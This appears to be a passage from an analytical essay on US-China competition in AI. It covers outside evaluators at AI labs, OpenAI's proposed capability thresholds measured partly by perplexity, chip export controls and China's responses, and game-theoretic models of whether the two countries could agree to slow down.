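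In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes an arrangement under which Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz concludes that these terms are useful but do not fulfil Altman's promise.

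He also thinks that Anthropic's evaluators have less than full access, and that both companies are protecting their intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman found a similar problem in arms control, where inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat also see secrets. METR now works inside both companies, which puts it in a good position to compare them but also gives each company a reason to limit what METR sees.

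The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. The American Conservative reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. Accenture might hesitate to publish bad news about a client paying it that much, which might make Anthropic's rivals reluctant to believe a favorable evaluation.

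### A common measure of progress

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different way for labs to watch one another. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. They gave the September pause as an example and said it had come at "a real competitive cost".

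OpenAI has proposed that labs agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The first test would be whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability *pᵢ* at each of *N* steps, its perplexity is

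exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*).

OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

A lab's perplexities over time show both how capable its models are and how fast it has been moving. If every lab published them promptly, rivals could see whether a promised slowdown had happened. They would also learn how close they were to one another, and in some one-shot game-theoretic models that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Perplexities are comparable only if labs use the same text, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at practical tasks without lowering its perplexity. A lab could therefore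 speed up the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August without any change in its published perplexities, which is one reason for OpenAI to propose other tests as well.

OpenAI may also want common standards for competitive reasons. If it has already spent heavily on monitoring, a rule that made rivals do the same would remove their cost advantage. This would benefit OpenAI and could still improve safety.

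### Cooperation without a slowdown

The labs cooperate more easily when the work does not affect who is ahead. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share safety research and information about threats. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards.

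These efforts help rivals get used to working together, which in a stag hunt might make them more willing to trust each other's promises. But tests of released models don't show what a lab is training now, and no company has to slow down to take part.

A more striking example is the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, withheld the details and brought forward their own move to newer encryption. Two close rivals thus showed restraint at the same time over a capability that both had. Neither had much to gain from publishing an attack, though, since doing so would have brought legal and political trouble and exposed its own systems. By contrast, a lab can profit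 from secretly training a better model. The announcement also let both companies advertise how powerful their unreleased models were.

The widest arrangement for outside checking is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. OpenAI says its four evaluators help fulfil the accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. This makes it harder to claim that OpenAI was matching Anthropic, because it had promised the president something similar in the meantime. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord in its announcement but not Altman's stronger pledge.

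Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement extends checks to companies that have not announced a slowdown. They may have agreed because they fear an accident at a rival, or because voluntary audits could help them avoid compulsory ones and defend themselves in court. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

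## What governments have done

Governments can cut off a rival's supply of chips, which companies mostly cannot do. In the models so far, each player chooses only its own speed, but since October 2022 the United States has also tried to limit China's. Evidence for distinguishing between the models might therefore be found in how the two governments treat each other's supplies, even if neither has slowed its own AI development.

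### Chip controls and countermeasures

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support. It tightened the controls in each of the next two years. China responded mainly by restricting exports of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It dominates the supply of these minerals.

| Date | United States | China |
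|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| July 2023 | | Announces export licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Extends the controls to more chips | |
| December 2024 | Tightens the controls again on the 2nd | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US on the 3rd |
| Spring 2025 | Raises tariffs; requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip; drops a planned worldwide rule on chip exports | Restricts rare earths |
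| Autumn 2025 | Lowers some tariffs; suspends for a year a rule extending export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Suspends many of its mineral restrictions |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies | Threatens countermeasures, then extends its suspension for some minerals |

The trade war of 2025 is the best evidence of reciprocity. China put export controls on rare earths in response to American tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the truce that followed, China agreed to effectively eliminate the controls and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). This fits a repeated game in which punishment is temporary, rather than permanent as in grim trigger. But the restraint applied to tariffs and minerals, and neither government agreed to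 develop AI more slowly.

The American chip controls look more like a steady effort to gain an advantage. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 rules each extended the one before, and none responded to a comparable Chinese step. In June 2026, during the truce, the Commerce Department moved to close "regulatory loopholes" in the controls, and China protested, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

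By November 2026 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the US government had wanted only to hold China back, it would probably not have allowed these sales. But they might still be a way of seeking advantage, since Nvidia favours some sales to China to build an American ecosystem for AI, as the Associated Press reported.

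### The rule on rented chips

The US government also left a gap in its export controls for years. A 2023 rule stopped exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country for a Chinese company, but it did not expressly stop data centres there from renting computing time to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an estimate that such rentals supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. Malaysia was the biggest hub for these rentals.

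A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends chip export controls to remote access. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses advanced American chips to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, and officials will judge applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

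How much this slows China depends on how fast its other computing power is growing. In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, a country that loses 24 per cent of it falls behind by

6 × log₂(1/0.76) = 2.4 months.

The think tank behind the 24 per cent figure had expected rentals to supply nearly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Losing a third would set China back about three and a half months. China's gap with the United States could widen by more than that if American companies rent the chips instead, or by less if enforcement is weak and smuggling increases.

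Domestic politics probably explains the rule's timing. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier (he soon returned) in a scandal that strengthened calls for tighter controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions that the new Congress would examine the administration's record on chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, to write the rule, according to BIS (2026). Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, blamed political pressure and power struggles between departments. A state newspaper has its own reasons to print that view, but Chen's explanation fits the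 sequence of events better than the idea that Washington was responding to Beijing's actions.

A two-player model treats a government as one player with one plan. The record suggests that the American wish to stay ahead sets the general direction of chip policy, while elections, scandals and rival departments affect when the policy tightens or loosens.

### China's patience

The two governments disagree about who broke the truce. American officials say that the rule only stops companies from getting around existing restrictions, and that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule departs from what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Restraint in a repeated game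 is harder to sustain when the players disagree about whether an action enforces existing terms or breaks them.

A week later, China nevertheless extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, several days before the suspension was due to expire. China could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Hindustan Times that Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, that American agencies had "different practices", and that China might still act.

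China's leaders may have been waiting to see how strictly the United States enforced the rule, or they may have wanted a quiet year before the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027. Or they may not have regarded the rule as Trump's own decision. Firms in Green and Porter's model similarly know that weak demand caused a fall in price, but they punish anyway.

China can let several breaches pass without inviting more, as long as Washington believes China could stop tolerating them. In the repeated dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of permanent punishment in each round was enough to deter cheating.

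The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If both sides knew it would end then, each would have a reason to break it early. If each truce period is one round of the same dilemma, and the players hardly discount a delay of a few months, each side will show restraint only if it sees at least an even chance of renewal. Trump told Xi in November that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. If the truce depends on two people, it may not outlast them. Changes of president weakened agreements in this way in the Intelligence Rising war games.

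### How Chinese developers responded

Chinese developers also worked around the controls. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied four American policy events: the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised chipmaking in the United States. For each event, they counted how often people "forked", or copied, projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

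Around these events, projects related to language models in the group associated with China gained an extra 0.143 forks (copies) per project per week compared with the week before the event, while those in the American group gained 0.012. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to computing power. The researchers also compared these projects with others unrelated to language models, to check whether Chinese developers had simply become more active on GitHub.

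Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and their study measures nationality poorly. It assigns a fork to China if it happened between midnight and 5:59 p.m. and to the United States if it happened later, so the "Chinese" group covers three-quarters of the day. Because GitHub's public records use Universal Time, this group also includes forks made during the European working day and the New York morning. Other events may also have affected the counts. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four events, and that alone could have led to a burst of copying.

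They also show that Chinese policy favoured open development before the controls existed, starting with the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015. Some of the later growth would therefore have happened anyway. But other evidence suggests that the controls had an effect. After October 2022, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards methods that need less computing power, and DeepSeek built V3 and its R1 model on a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules.

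If the controls did cause some of this, they partly undermined themselves without any retaliation by the Chinese government. Developers who could lose access to American technology had a reason to prefer models they could run and modify on their own.

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so China's open releases leave less of its labs' capability hidden. Most leading American models are closed, so Chinese labs know them in less detail than American labs know Chinese models. But an open release doesn't reveal what a Chinese lab is training now, so it would not help an inspector check whether China was keeping to a pause.

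### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks on AI under Trump began badly. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that Chinese groups were running "industrial-scale" operations to steal the best American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The White House did not confirm this at the time, and four months later little had come of it.

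Xi visited Washington in late September as planned, and the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Kratsios said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

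A channel like this could prevent conflicts that start by mistake. In the example based on Green and Porter's model, false alarms in 5 per cent of rounds caused two honest players to spend a sixth of their time punishing each other. If phone calls cleared up most of these alarms and cut the rate to 1 per cent, that share would fall to about 4 per cent. But the calls would help only if each side believed the other's explanation, and a government that had deliberately launched an AI cyberattack would also call it an accident. The channel would be more useful if each government could support its account with evidence.

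A channel for reporting accidents would address a separate danger from the race itself, and it would not show whether either country had slowed down.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have also not settled what counts as a major action or how much a person must do. An inspector might find an officer at the controls but be unable to tell whether the officer was making decisions or just approving the machine's suggestions.

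The agreement is also weak evidence of reciprocity because each side may have promised only what it would have done anyway. Generals and presidents usually want to stay in command whatever their enemies do. That could change if automated forces became fast enough to defeat forces that waited for human approval. Each side would then be tempted to cheat, and the other would be slow to find out without monitoring. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI, in which the United States "must stay ahead".

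### Reactions to the call for a slower pace

Both governments rejected a slowdown when American companies asked for one in September. Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said rushing through regulation would lose the race to China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. After the Washington summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and estimated its lead at one to two years. By November he was willing to consider moderate safety rules, as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

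Amodei has argued that a larger lead over China would give democracies the "breathing room" to develop AI more slowly. If Trump's estimate is right, the United States already has considerable room and has not used it to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a leader at the safety threshold will wait for a rival that is almost three years behind if the danger is high enough and the leader expects the rival to pace after catching up. Trump apparently doubts both conditions, so his behaviour is consistent with several models. He may think the risk is so low that racing is best, or he may expect China to race whatever he does.

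Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government saw the appeal for a slowdown as an attempt by the United States to preserve its dominance. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering". His essay had asked for both cooperation with China and continued restrictions on its chips, which made that reaction easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader lets the follower catch up, whereas Amodei's plan would keep China behind. China's rejection of his plan is therefore not good evidence that it would refuse to match an American slowdown.

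In June Xi warned of a possible "loss of control" of AI, and a month later he called on countries to keep it under human control. In Shenzhen he asked the United States to coordinate with China on guarding against the risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These warnings might mean Chinese leaders consider a disaster more likely than Trump does. If so, the United States, as the more optimistic government, could be preventing a mutual slowdown, as in the example where one state put the risk at 10 per cent and the other at 22.

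But Xi gives up nothing by issuing a warning, and a leader whose country is behind would want the rival country to worry. Chinese officials also have more ordinary reasons to fear American AI. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could help attackers exploit weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure, the Associated Press reported.

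The United States and China each want the other to act first. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States showed that safety rules bound its own companies. In Washington, David Sacks said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown, and he argued that AI commitments, unlike nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union, would be impossible to verify.

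Sacks's conclusion requires both of his premises, that there is no trust and no verification. If the race is a stag hunt, enough trust would sustain cooperation even without verification. If it is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even imperfect verification could replace trust. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to deter one at the start of a pause.

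The administration's chip rule also implies that some verification is possible. To enforce it, American officials must find out whether a data centre in Malaysia is renting the equivalent of 750 chips to companies with Chinese owners. They can demand this information because the data centre needs American chips. They can't demand it from a data centre inside China that runs on Chinese chips, and knowing who rents a chip doesn't show them what is trained on it. Sacks is therefore largely right about what American officials can check today.

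The United States might be able to check more under an agreement, because China might accept American inspectors if it could send its own. Trump seems unwilling to allow that. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between verification and secrecy in other arms races.

Some analysts propose cooperation that requires neither inspections nor slower AI development. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, regardless of what the other does. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du think that both governments face a prisoner's dilemma over speed but share an interest in containing AI cyber incidents before they spread through other countries. Both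 proposals rely on safety measures that benefit a country even if it acts alone, but neither would resolve the dilemma over speed.

### Whether there is one race

Some observers doubt that the United States and China are competing for the same thing. The Associated Press describes American companies as pursuing the most advanced AI with ever more computing power, and China as pursuing worldwide adoption of cheaper, open models. Several scholars dispute the idea of an AI arms race altogether. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, lists some of them and argues that companies and politicians use the story of a race to resist regulation.

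Doubt about whether China is racing towards superintelligence matters because it affects how much risk the United States should accept. In the first payoff table for two states, if each racer has a 22 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a state should stop if it is at least 48 per cent confident that its rival isn't racing. If the United States wrongly assumes that China is racing, it could be running that risk with no rival to beat.

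One reply is that China has stayed close to the frontier, whatever its aims are. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months, according to Abiri. These figures are from early 2025 and cover released models, not those that labs keep private. A country that can build models nearly as good as the best could also change its goals quickly. The two countries' aims are also becoming less distinct. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models of its own to counter China's.

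Another reply is that a mistaken belief in a race can produce a real one. If American leaders speed up because they think China is racing, China has to decide how to respond, whatever it originally wanted. Abiri notes that even critics of the arms-race story accept that perceived competition shapes policy.

The November chip rule may help to settle the question, because it directly affects only one of the two countries. From February, when the 90 days run out, the rule should reduce China's computing power and leave America's unchanged or larger. If American leaders are reacting to China, they should then feel less pressure to hurry. If they continue exactly as before, either they are not reacting much to China or they think Chinese companies have found a way round the rule.

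### Agreements without the United States or China

Other governments have tried to set rules for AI without waiting for the two leaders, the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

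In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more capable player, so restraint by anyone else does not reduce it. If that model is right, the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter more than those of the six governments. Countries without leading AI companies can still influence the race if they control something the leaders need. Malaysia may have more influence than most of them because it hosts many of the data centres that Chinese companies use. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such records could help outsiders detect a secret training programme that used chips in Malaysia.

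On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The United States is unlikely to support one. Four days earlier, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His administration has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern the technology.

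China says it wants global rules for AI, and in July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to promote them. The organisation has 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The United States leads Pax Silica, which works with countries such as Japan, Britain and Australia on AI supply chains. Some observers see the Chinese organisation as a response to the American one, which would make the alliances a form of competition. Neither group can check what AI systems its leading member is training.
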